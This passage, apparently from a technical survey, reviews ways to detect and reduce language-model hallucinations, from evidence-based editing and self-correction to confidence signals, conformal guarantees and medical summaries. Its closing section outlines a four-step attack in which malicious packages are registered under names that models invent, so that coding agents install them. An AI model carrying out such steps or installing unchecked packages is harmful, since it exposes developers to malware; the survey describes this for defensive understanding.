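RARR (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) checks a draft against evidence from the web. A model turns the draft into questions, and the system searches for each one and selects the most relevant passage. The model edits the draft only if it judges that the passage and the draft imply different answers to the question, and the system rejects very large edits.

Searching with neutral questions gives better evidence than searching for the draft's own sentences. For example, a search for the claim that California produces the most peaches returned an article supporting it, while a search for "Which state produces the most peaches?" returned a newer article naming South Carolina.

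The researchers tested RARR on text from Google's PaLM and LaMDA models. Human raters found that RARR raised the share of sentences fully supported by evidence from 35% to 43% in factual answers, from 25% to 32% in written reasoning and from 13% to 28% in dialogue. At least 90% of the edited passages kept their original intent. An older editor, EFEC, raised support to around 50% but kept the intent of only 6% to 40% of passages, often because it cut several sentences down to one.

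Most sentences still lacked full support after RARR's edits, partly because it tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. RARR also introduced errors. One draft correctly stated that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC, but RARR changed this to MeTV after finding a page about watching it on that channel. In another case, it corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four but left the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand.

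CounterRefine applies a similar idea to newer models. It includes the draft answer in its extra searches to find pages that confirm or contradict that answer. The model then keeps or revises the answer, and a simple program rejects revisions that the quoted evidence doesn't appear to mention. Compared with a single search, CounterRefine raised accuracy on SimpleQA from 67.3% to 73.1% with GPT-5 and from 63.7% to 67.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

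With Claude, CounterRefine fixed 180 answers, only about 12% of the wrong ones, and harmed 8, about 0.3% of those that were already right. It is unclear how much the second search contributes, because on 300 HotpotQA questions, simply asking the models to reconsider produced gains of 4 to 5 points, about as much as the full method.

### Can models correct themselves?

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that having a model review its answer without new information usually doesn't help. They had models answer a question, criticize the answer and then answer again. The table gives accuracy on grade-school math (GSM8K) and on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

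| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | Reviewing only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, math | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, math | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The last column shows why earlier studies were so optimistic. They used an answer key, which isn't available in ordinary use, to stop the review as soon as an answer was right, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one.

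Newer models give a more mixed picture. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, studied 29 open models, including several reasoning models, on three tests. Review lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. The result depends on three numbers:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

- a is the share of first answers that are right.
- r is the share of wrong answers that review fixes.
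- h is the share of right answers that review spoils.

A model that is right 90% of the time must therefore be more than nine times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, passed this kind of test on grade-school math. It fixed 48% of its wrong answers and spoiled 4% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy from about 80% to 86%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus was right more often to begin with, at 92.5%, and review fixed 27 answers but spoiled 31. (A length limit cut off about half of its first attempts, so it might do better without one.)

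The largest gain on math, from 17% to 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, may come from better formatting rather than corrected errors. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) found that review can raise a score just by putting an answer into a form that the grading software can read. A model called Hy3 gained 8 points on the same math test, but review never changed the content of an answer when the software could read both the original and the reviewed version. Llama's starting score of 17% is low enough for grade-school math to suggest a similar problem.

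So the 2023 title is too sweeping for today's models, but review without evidence is still unreliable, especially for facts. In *FactCorrector* (2026), Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's 2025 open reasoning model, correct long answers written by people and other models. The table shows how much the share of supported claims changed, on a scale from −2 to 2, where 0 means no change.

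| What the reviewer could use | Simple explanations | Biographies | History answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | +0.21 | −0.28 | −0.49 |
| Passages found for the question | +0.33 | +0.48 | −0.03 |
| Evidence for each claim (RAC) | +0.34 | +0.51 | +0.12 |
| Evidence for each claim (FactCorrector) | +0.36 | +0.40 | 0.00 |

Without evidence, the model made the biographies and history answers worse. The history answers were already about 89% accurate, which left little room for improvement, even with good evidence. The comparison between the last two rows is less reliable because the system that graded the results also guides FactCorrector's edits.

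### Help from a second model or a program

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that models can often fix an error once something else has found it. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) tested this with medical exam questions and patient records. A judge model flagged unsupported claims in each model's explanation, and that model then rewrote the explanation. On the exam questions, the share of GPT-5.4-mini's claims that a reference contradicted fell from 4.2% to 2.0%. Llama 3.2 3B didn't improve measurably on any type of error. A reviewer would probably help less in ordinary use, because the same judge flagged the errors and graded the rewrites, and it had a reference explanation for the exam questions.

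The reviewer also has to be right, because a model can give up a correct answer when told it is wrong. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a chemistry model that, when told its answers were wrong, abandoned 22% to 32% of the correct ones and fixed only about 6% of the incorrect ones. General-purpose models have largely overcome this weakness, according to Queen and Zou's retests, but a specialized model may still have it.

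Some checks don't need a model's judgment. A program can run code against tests, redo a calculation, look up whether a cited court case exists, or test a decision against rules translated into logic. Such checks are reliable but narrow. For example, CounterRefine's program accepts a new date if part of it appears in the quoted evidence. It therefore let the model change the date of the boxer Manny Pacquiao's wedding from the correct 10 May 1999 to 10 May 2000, based on a misleading web page.

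### Several reviewers, shared mistakes

If three reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of errors get past all three. If they always miss the same errors, the second and third reviewers catch nothing the first missed.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites a comparison of 71 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap is greater between related models and, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), between more accurate ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

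Debate, in which models read each other's answers and revise their own, can increase the overlap in their errors. Huang and colleagues found that debate among copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% on math with nine responses, while a vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, report that debate among copies of small models used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as separate self-correction, with equal or lower accuracy. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debate made the group unanimously wrong 3 to 7 percentage points more often than separate reflection did. Of 100 failed debates examined in *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), 65 failed because the models reinforced each other's false assumptions.

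A better final answer also doesn't guarantee a more accurate explanation. Jang and colleagues compared a single model against three kinds of multi-agent collaboration, across four models and three tasks. Collaboration improved task scores in 23 of the 36 comparisons. Hallucinations in the explanations clearly fell in only four comparisons, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and clearly rose in eight. Going from three agents to seven made almost no difference.

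Adding a stronger model helps more, but may make the weaker ones redundant. When GPT-5.4-mini replaced Llama 3.2 3B as the final editor of a Llama team, the rate of contradicted claims on the exam questions fell from 14.8% to 4.4%. The rate for GPT-5.4-mini alone was 4.2%.

When several models rewrite a text in turn, it is best to check for hallucinations early. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) found that a checker caught 72.0% of hallucinations in the first output but only 50.9% after three further rewrites.

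### What checking costs and what it damages

Mahajan's biography contains about four claims. The table shows the estimated work of checking them after drafting, assuming one question per claim, one edit in RARR, and three passages per claim in FactCorrector.

| Method | Extra model calls | Searches | Source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Verification, full version | 10 | 0 | Four stages, though the questions can run in parallel |
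| RARR | 8 | 4 | Checks run one after another, since each uses the latest text |
| FactCorrector | At least 48 | 4 | It compares every claim with every passage |

FactCorrector's computation grows fastest with draft length, because a longer draft adds both claims and passages. A draft with eight claims would need at least 192 comparisons. CounterRefine needs only one extra model call and two or three searches, but it handles a single short answer.

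Correcting a draft can damage true statements, which can be a bigger problem than the delay. People who checked 30 of FactCorrector's corrections found that it had fixed 67% of the false claims but fully preserved only 61% of the true ones. The average answer had 2.3 false claims and 4.4 true ones, so the system fixed about 1.5 errors and lost about 1.2 true claims per answer. Some of those losses may be deletions, which are usually less harmful than new errors.

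A system can limit the damage from its edits by changing text only when the evidence clearly contradicts it. On passages that were already almost fully supported, RARR made no edit 90% of the time. When Gao, Dai and colleagues removed the step that checks whether the evidence disagrees with the text, RARR made more unnecessary changes. For example, it changed the explanation of how a starfish reached the Great Barrier Reef from ocean currents to ships' ballast water, although the evidence was only a general statement about invasive species.

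### Training a model to check itself

Verify, a method from February 2026, builds the check into the model, so it needs no separate reviewer. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, created training examples from about 88,000 trivia questions:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A stronger model writes a related question that tests the answer, for example by rephrasing the original.
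3. The model answers the new question without seeing its first answer.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the new question and answer in view.
5. The stronger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer, and otherwise with an abstention.

The researchers kept only examples where a right first answer passed the check or a wrong one failed it. The training data therefore contain no cases where the model repeats the same mistake, which is the kind of error self-checking is most likely to miss.

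Training on these examples could also teach the model the false answers in them. Verify prevents this by leaving false answers out of the training loss. If a first answer gives 1984 as the year of Mahajan's death, that answer stays in the model's input so that the model learns to check it, but training does not make "1984" more likely. A stricter version, used in the table below, also leaves everything before the last false answer out of the loss.

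The table compares Verify with knowledge probing, a form of the refusal-aware tuning described earlier. Each cell gives the share of all TriviaQA questions answered correctly and the share answered wrongly.

| Model | Before | Knowledge probing | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0% / 22.0% | 64.3% / 6.9% | 74.7% / 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% / 14.8% | 70.2% / 9.5% | 75.8% / 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1% / 32.2% | 52.9% / 7.9% | 61.1% / 10.5% |
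| Gemma 3 12B | 76.8% / 23.1% | 62.4% / 6.4% | 70.9% / 7.2% |

With Verify, Gemma 2 9B gave less than half as many wrong answers but lost 2.3 correct answers per 100 questions. Knowledge probing avoided three more errors than Verify but lost ten more correct answers, so it is the better choice only if an error does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Altinisik and colleagues report that hallucinations fell by 9.7% to 53.3% overall, and that recall, the share of known answers that the model still gives, fell by 0.4% to 5.7%. Some of the reductions in the table are larger.

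There is weaker evidence that leaving out false answers prevents the model from learning them. Without this step, five of the eight models tested gave fewer wrong answers than with the stricter version, but all eight also gave fewer correct ones. The main benefit of the step therefore seems to be that the model abstains less often on questions it can answer correctly.

Verify also helped on other question sets, though many errors remained. On HotpotQA, 54% of Gemma 2 9B's attempted answers were right, up from 44%. The researchers tested only short factual questions and models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Developers can't simply reuse the training examples for a different family of models. After training on examples made with Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B abstained on only 1.5% of questions.

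## Withholding an answer, stating confidence and referring to a person

Verify trains a model to abstain when its own check fails. An operator who can't retrain a model can get a similar effect by adding a signal that estimates how likely an answer is to be right, a threshold below which the system withholds the answer, and a fallback, such as "I don't know", a request for more detail, a further search or referral to a person. The choice of signal matters most, because no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same score. Reinforcement learning can instead build the decision to withhold an answer into the model, as described earlier.

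### Four signals of confidence

The confidence signal that takes the least compute is the probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. This probability reflects uncertainty about wording as well as uncertainty about facts. A model that always gives Paris as the capital of France may still divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". Long answers also have lower probabilities than short ones because their probability is the product of more token probabilities.

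A system can also ask the model how confident it is. This works with any commercial model, but the stated confidence is also generated text, and its accuracy depends on training such as RLCR.

Measuring agreement across samples avoids both problems. The system runs the same question several times and counts how many answers match the main one. The two-answer rule that Kalai and colleagues tested is the smallest version of this method.

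Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested on five sets of questions, turns agreement into a finer measure:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question.
3. Estimate the probability P of each group, by adding up the probabilities of its answers or just counting them.
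4. Calculate the entropy:

semantic entropy = −sum of P × ln P over all groups

If all ten answers name Portugal as the country whose national music is fado, the entropy is 0. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may sometimes answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. If its ten answers split six to four, the entropy is 0.67. Ten different answers would give 2.30.

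The table shows how well four signals separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance), averaged over 30 combinations of model and question set.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.79 |
| Model's own judgment of whether its answer is true | 0.70 |
| Entropy of token probabilities | 0.69 |
| Probe on internal activations | 0.69 |

These were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models from 2023. The models' own judgments improved with size, so the gap may be smaller today.

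Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. When Llama 2 gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the software put the two dates in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

### Errors that the model repeats

Agreement and semantic entropy measure whether answers vary, not whether they are true. If a model has learned the wrong year for Mahajan's death and gives it ten times out of ten, agreement is perfect and the entropy is 0, just as they would be if the year were correct. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not help with such errors, which are common even in strong models. When Kalai and colleagues applied the two-answer rule, the model had judged its two answers consistent in every case where a wrong answer remained.

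This limits how well semantic entropy can serve as the hospital "safety gate" that *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* suggests. The gate would let through a wrong dose if the model gave the same one every time. The article also recommends that models answer from approved sources and refuse when those sources contain no evidence, which would catch some of these errors.

"Confabulation" has nearly opposite meanings in the literature. Farquhar and colleagues use it for an error that changes with the random seed, while Kim and colleagues use it for one that persists through every rewording, so a method that detects one kind may miss the other.

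In their re-evaluation of 14 methods, Kim and colleagues also tested the effect of letting a model express doubt. They sorted wrong answers by how the model responded to other wordings and instructions. With instructions that asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were confident under every condition. When they added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, that share fell to 4%, and the share for which the model expressed uncertainty at least once rose from 2% to 32%. Methods based on uncertainty failed to detect half of the errors that stayed confident, compared with about a third of the confident errors without the added instruction.

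The most useful uncertainty signal depended on the error. Wording was most useful where the model admitted doubt, agreement in meaning did most to correct errors that a new wording could fix, and internal activations were most useful for errors that no wording could fix.

Kim and colleagues conclude that hallucination detectors mostly pick up expressed uncertainty, which they don't count as hallucination. This is probably too harsh, because they apply the uncertainty label to any question that the model never gets right and expresses doubt about under at least one condition. The model may still have answered the original question confidently and wrongly, in which case flagging the answer was useful.

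### What a higher threshold costs

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and the system compares each answer with ten more samples. The numbers in this table are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Samples that must agree | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 72 | 28 | 28% |
| At least 4 | 85 | 69 | 16 | 19% |
| At least 7 | 70 | 62 | 8 | 11% |
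| At least 9 | 50 | 47 | 3 | 6% |

Requiring four matches removes 12 wrong answers and only three correct ones. Raising the threshold from seven to nine removes five wrong answers and 15 correct ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a correct one does good. The model repeats the last three errors almost every time, so an even stricter threshold would mostly remove correct answers.

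Combining signals can help if they fail on different questions. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined an instruction to abstain when evidence is insufficient with a gate that blocks weakly supported answers. The gate uses this score:

support deficit = 1 − (A + P + C) ÷ 3

- A is the share of three sampled answers that agree.
- P measures how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded.
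- C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text.

The system abstains if the model declines or the deficit is above 0.55. With both rules, it made the right decision on 96% to 98% of 50 questions and hallucinated on at most 4%.

The instruction accounted for most of the improvement. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the instruction alone scored the same as the instruction and gate combined, and with GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding the gate produced one more correct decision. The gate alone scored between 76% and 82%, while a program that always abstained would have scored 80%, because abstaining was correct on 40 of the 50 questions.

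The gate did worst when two sources contradicted each other. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini picked one source and repeated its answer, and the gate let 70% of these answers through. At the lowest values Hintsanen reports for such cases (A = 0.67, P = 0.46 and C = 0.26), the deficit is 0.54, just under the limit. The gate was more useful as a second check on a model that followed instructions poorly. On 100 questions with no supporting text, GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained as instructed only 62 times, while the gate blocked every answer.

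### Setting the threshold from labelled examples

A hand-picked threshold such as 0.55 does not indicate how many errors will get through. Conformal methods choose the threshold from examples that people have labelled right or wrong, and provide a statistical guarantee. The guarantee assumes that new questions come from the same population as the labelled examples.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied this to whole answers. They take the lowest threshold that satisfies

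(wrong answers still given + 1) ÷ (labelled questions + 1) ≤ α

where α is the error rate that the operator will accept. With 99 labelled questions and α = 10%, the threshold may let through at most nine wrong answers, since (9 + 1) ÷ 100 is 10%. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next question is an error too.

The table shows results for Google's Gemini Pro, a 2023 model, on questions about when a person could have visited a place, with 3,200 labelled questions and α = 10%. The last column was calculated from the other two.

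| Signal | Abstained | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 21.9% | 8.4% | 10.8% |
| Matching samples, compared one by one | 11.2% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| Matching samples, compared in one prompt | 11.7% | 8.2% | 9.3% |

Counting matches halved the number of abstentions, because some answers were long and token probabilities are a poor guide to long answers. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the signals did about equally well.

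The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. Using token probabilities, the system stayed within the 10% limit, but almost 11% of the answers users received were wrong. A system that answers only half of all questions could meet the same limit with 20% of its answers wrong.

Calibrating on a small set of labelled questions gives erratic results. When the system compared all samples in one prompt, it abstained on 10% of questions after calibration on 10 examples, 50% after 15 and 12% after 20. The formula allows no errors with 15 examples and one error with 20.

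### Keeping only the claims that pass

If a model withholds a whole biography because one date is doubtful, the reader loses the rest of it. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that removes individual claims instead.

1. Split each answer into atomic claims and score every claim, for example by how many of five other samples contain it. People label each claim true or false.
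2. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off at which every remaining claim is true.
3. Sort the 99 cut-offs from smallest to largest and take the 90th.
4. In a new answer, keep only the claims that score above that number.

In an example with invented scores, Mahajan's biography says that he was an Indian judge (5), that he was a politician (4), that he became Chief Justice in 1954 (3), and that he died on a date that is false (2). The cut-off for this answer is 2, which keeps only the three true claims because they score above it. If the false date had appeared in all five samples, the cut-off would have been 5 and would have removed every claim.

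The guarantee comes from ranking the cut-offs. A new answer also has a lowest safe cut-off, though nobody knows it. If the new answer comes from the same population as the 99 labelled answers, its cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th labelled cut-off, in which case every claim the system keeps is true. The guarantee holds for any model and any scores, though bad scores make the system delete more claims.

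Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three datasets. It raised the share of biographies without a false claim from about 25% to 80% and kept about half the claims. On questions from Google searches, it raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 points and removed a quarter of the claims. On math problems, it achieved a similar gain by removing only a tenth of the claims.

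The 90% is an average over both possible sets of labelled answers and new answers. With 99 labelled answers, the true rate for any one set typically differs from 90% by about three points. When Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 answers, the measured rate varied by about nine points.

### Where the guarantee stops

Rates can be much lower on some topics even when the average is 90%. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, applied the basic method to GPT-3.5 biographies and found that it was less reliable for people whose Wikipedia pages had few readers. They adjust the cut-off to the subject, so the system keeps more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones. An operator has to choose in advance which groups the 90% guarantee covers, and extending it to every possible kind of question would mean removing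 almost every claim.

The guarantee also lapses when conditions change after calibration. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set the cut-off with claims written by GPT-4 and then applied it to answers from a small Qwen model. The share of answers without a false claim fell below the target, most of all in math. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found that changing the temperature, or storing parameters less precisely to save memory, undermined the calibration of eight small models. An operator should therefore recalibrate after every model update, although labelling a new set takes time.

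Finally, the method may leave very little text. An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. Chen and colleagues could restore the target rate by adding false claims to the calibration set as well, but this left many more answers empty. They recommend reporting how often any text remains and whether it still answers the question. Better scores help, and they don't have to take much computation. A small classifier that tests whether the source text implies a claim did at least as well as language models that rated the claims, with about a thirtieth of the computation of gpt-oss-20b in a single pass.

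Another way to keep more text is to lower the guarantee when the question is hard, as Cherian and colleagues do. When GPT-3.5 gave a short answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly all of it, but a 63% guarantee let almost all of it stay. With guarantees between 50% and 85%, they could keep at least 70% of the claims in most answers to their medical questions. They also combined several scores into one, which raised the share of claims kept at a 90% guarantee from 24% to 39%. All these guarantees depend on labels from GPT-3.5, which judged whether a reference answer supported each claim.

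Deleting claims one at a time can also remove a step that later steps in a chain of reasoning depend on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the method to such chains.

### Hedged wording

A system can also give a doubtful answer and say that it is doubtful. Kim and colleagues count "I am not sure but maybe ..." as expressed uncertainty, along with abstention, because in both cases the reader knows to check. Of 24 researchers they surveyed, 23 agreed that studies should distinguish such answers from hallucinations, but only four had done so in their own work. A fall in a published hallucination rate may therefore mean that a model answers more questions correctly, abstains more often or only hedges more often.

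A hedge such as "I'm not sure" is useful only if the model uses it selectively, because readers learn nothing from a hedge that precedes every answer. Verbal hedges are also vague, since one reader may take "probably" to mean 60% and another 90%. A number is clearer, provided that answers marked 70% are right about 70% of the time.

Readers can also misinterpret a stated confidence. The 63% in the vaccine example is the chance that the whole answer is free of false claims. If the answer contains four claims and their errors are independent, each claim has about an 89% chance of being true, so a reader who applies the 63% to each sentence will trust the answer too little. A reader who sees "90% guaranteed" on a biography of an obscure person may trust it too much, because the figure is an average over all subjects.

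A less specific answer is often better than a hedged one. Mohri and Hashimoto's framework lets a system fall back on a vaguer claim, so a model that is unsure which farm Abraham Lincoln was born on could answer "Kentucky". For BSkyB, "1998" would have been correct and supported by every sample.

### People make mistakes too

Referring doubtful answers to a person is a mitigation with an error rate of its own. Mohri and Hashimoto found so many errors in earlier fact-checks by crowd workers that they labelled their test data themselves. (Mistakes of this kind also weaken a conformal guarantee, which is only as good as its labels.)

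The earlier example of 1,000 answers assumed a perfect reviewer. Real reviewers make mistakes, so the formula for automatic repair applies to them too. A reviewer who corrects 80% of the flagged false answers and makes 2% of the flagged correct ones wrong leaves 38 false answers, including the 20 that the detector missed. Compared with withholding every flagged answer, this gives users about 152 more correct answers and 18 more false ones. Referral is therefore better unless a false answer does more than about eight times as much harm as a correct one does good. If the reviewer corrects only half of the flagged false answers, 62 false answers remain.

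Reviewers fix a smaller share of errors when they over-rely on the model, approving answers because they look right. The detector may encourage this, because a reviewer who finds that most warnings are false alarms, as in the example, has reason to check the next one less carefully. Better models make the problem worse because they make fewer errors, so a larger share of the warnings is false.

Citations give a reviewer quick access to the evidence, but they do harm if the reviewer treats a working link as proof. The HalluHard tests showed that real sources often fail to support the claims attached to them. A quotation beside each claim would make checking quicker.

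Highlighting doubtful claims carries a similar risk. It draws attention to the errors that the detector finds, but it may make the errors that the detector misses look safer. The detector is most likely to miss the confident errors that a model repeats every time.

An operator can measure these effects by mixing answers with known errors into the reviewers' ordinary work. Some reviewers would see plain text and others would see text with citations or highlights. The operator would then compare how many errors each group fixes, how many correct answers it makes wrong and how long it takes. The test should include errors that the detector missed, to show whether highlights make reviewers overlook errors that are not highlighted. The test is also useful where a professional has to sign off the result, since a signature does not show how carefully anyone checked.

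## Medicine, summaries, software, agents and images

The difficulty of checking an answer depends on the task. Software can look up a package name in a fraction of a second, while a physician needs several minutes to compare a summary with a patient's chart, and no reference source lists the right treatment for every patient. Missed errors also do more harm in some tasks than in others, so a check that is too slow for one task may be worth the delay in another.

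### Medical notes and advice

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, 10 physicians wrote 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts. Most of the feedback was positive. When the physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. But one summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, as "severe" instead of "moderate", which could lead a physician to choose the wrong treatment.

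These comments don't give error rates, because physicians report only the errors they notice. Omissions are harder to notice than invented statements, since the summary contains nothing suspicious to look up, so their true share of errors may be even higher.

A test of medical summaries should report two rates:

- hallucination rate = unsupported statements ÷ all statements in the summary
- omission rate = needed facts left out ÷ all needed facts in the chart

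Suppose a chart contains 20 facts that the next doctor needs, and a cautious filter deletes every doubtful statement from the summary.

| Summary | Needed facts included | Unsupported statements | Hallucination rate | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 16 | 2 | 11% | 20% |
| After the filter | 12 | 0 | 0% | 40% |

The filtered summary has a hallucination rate of zero, but if one of the four facts it lost is a penicillin allergy, it may be the more dangerous of the two summaries.

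A checker can find inventions by looking in the chart for support for each statement in the summary. Finding omissions requires medical judgment, because the checker has to decide whether each fact in the chart belongs in the summary. The repair methods described earlier mostly check only for inventions.

*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* measured hallucination and omission rates in advice on treating strokes caused by a blocked artery. Across six models, the mean hallucination rate was 33.6% for a single model and 20.6% for a system of cooperating agents. The omission rate also fell, from 38.5% to 24.5%, so the agents did not reduce hallucinations just by writing less. This is a better result than Jang and colleagues got from most of their multi-agent systems. But 20.6% is still high for an emergency decision. In one failed case, the system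 identified the relevant details but reached the wrong conclusion because of hallucinated content.

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such research. The checklist cites a review of 30 studies, only two of which tested their systems on data from outside institutions and only one of which analyzed the risks to patients. Without a risk analysis, an error in the severity of a condition counts the same as a wrong appointment time. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* assessed harm in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits. Individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, though a low average does not rule out a few serious ones. Different types of error also seemed to appear in different parts of the summaries. A hospital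 that found such a pattern in its own system could tell reviewers where to look for each type.

Some parts of a medical text are easy to check automatically. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside system that gives the model all the measurements it may mention, then rejects any text containing a number that doesn't appear in the input. The filter stops invented numbers but not misinterpreted ones. If a patient's pulse is 88, a text that gives 88 as the oxygen level would pass. So would a text that says "severe" instead of "moderate", because the filter checks only numbers.

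The paper also cites MedROAD V2, a system that must search the web to verify clinical text. The searches cut its hallucination rate from about 10% to 3% but made it three to five times slower. That delay would matter little for a letter that a doctor signs later in the day, but it could rule out such searches for a bedside alert, and the bedside system does not use this method.

False details can also come from the input, for instance when a referral letter names a test that does not exist. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a non-medical evaluation of this problem, which asks a model about something nonexistent both directly ("Does X exist?") and indirectly ("How is X usually applied?"). The model passes only if it rejects the premise both times, because some models reject it when asked directly but accept it when the question takes it for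 granted. A clinical system could therefore ask the model separately whether each test and drug in a letter exists before asking for advice.

### Summaries of a supplied text

When a user supplies the text to be summarized, that text contains all the evidence needed to check the summary. A program can split the summary into sentences and test whether the text supports each one, as in the citation checks described earlier.

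Vectara, a company that sells retrieval and hallucination-detection software, ranks models by how often they hallucinate when summarizing. In late 2025 it introduced a harder test with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, from news stories to a processor manual. Vectara prompts each model to use only the passage, draw no inferences and keep the summary to at most 20% of the original length. Its detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The hallucination rate is the share of completed summaries that fall below that threshold. Vectara reports refusals separately so that readers can see whether a model often declines difficult articles.

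Reasoning models did surprisingly badly. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. The best result, 3.3%, came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model. Newer versions have since replaced most of these models.

Vectara's results don't establish that reasoning makes summaries less faithful, though it might, perhaps because the model adds its own inferences. Vectara compared different models, not the same model with reasoning on and off, and the models may also write summaries of different lengths. If each claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported and errors are independent, a summary with three claims has about a 3% chance of failing and one with ten claims has about a 10% chance. Length alone could therefore produce a gap nearly as large as the one between Flash-Lite and the reasoning models. It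 could also help explain why longer articles led to more failures, since the length limit allows longer summaries of them. Operators can test whether reasoning helps by running the same model with and without it on their own documents and counting unsupported claims as well as failed summaries.

The detector makes mistakes too. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which Vectara's own researchers co-wrote, discusses the challenges of relying on HHEM. Suppose the detector catches 80% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags 2% of faithful ones. A measured rate of 3.3% would then correspond to a true rate of about 1.7%, and a measured 13.6% to about 15%. The gap between these rates would still be large, but a difference of half a point between two leading models could easily come from the detector's errors.

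A useless summary can also pass this test, because Vectara checks only whether the article supports the summary. One accurate sentence about a minor detail would count as a success. As in medicine, a complete test would also check whether the summary includes the main points.

### Code and invented packages

Programmers routinely download packages of reusable code from public registries. A model may suggest a package that does not exist, or one that exists only for another programming language.

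To measure how often models invent package names, Spracklen and colleagues put about 40,000 programming questions to 16 models and collected more than a million package recommendations (*PackMonitor*, 2026). Invented names were common, and *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) adds that the rate depended on the model, its size and the programming language.

An invented name would normally just cause an error message when someone tried to install the package. But *PackMonitor* describes how attackers could exploit the mistake:

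1. The attacker asks popular models many programming questions.
2. The attacker collects the invented names that come up most often.
3. The attacker registers malicious packages under those names.
4. A programmer or coding agent follows a model's suggestion and installs one.

The attack works best on names that a model repeats. Agreement between samples, a useful sign of confidence elsewhere, is therefore least reassuring here.

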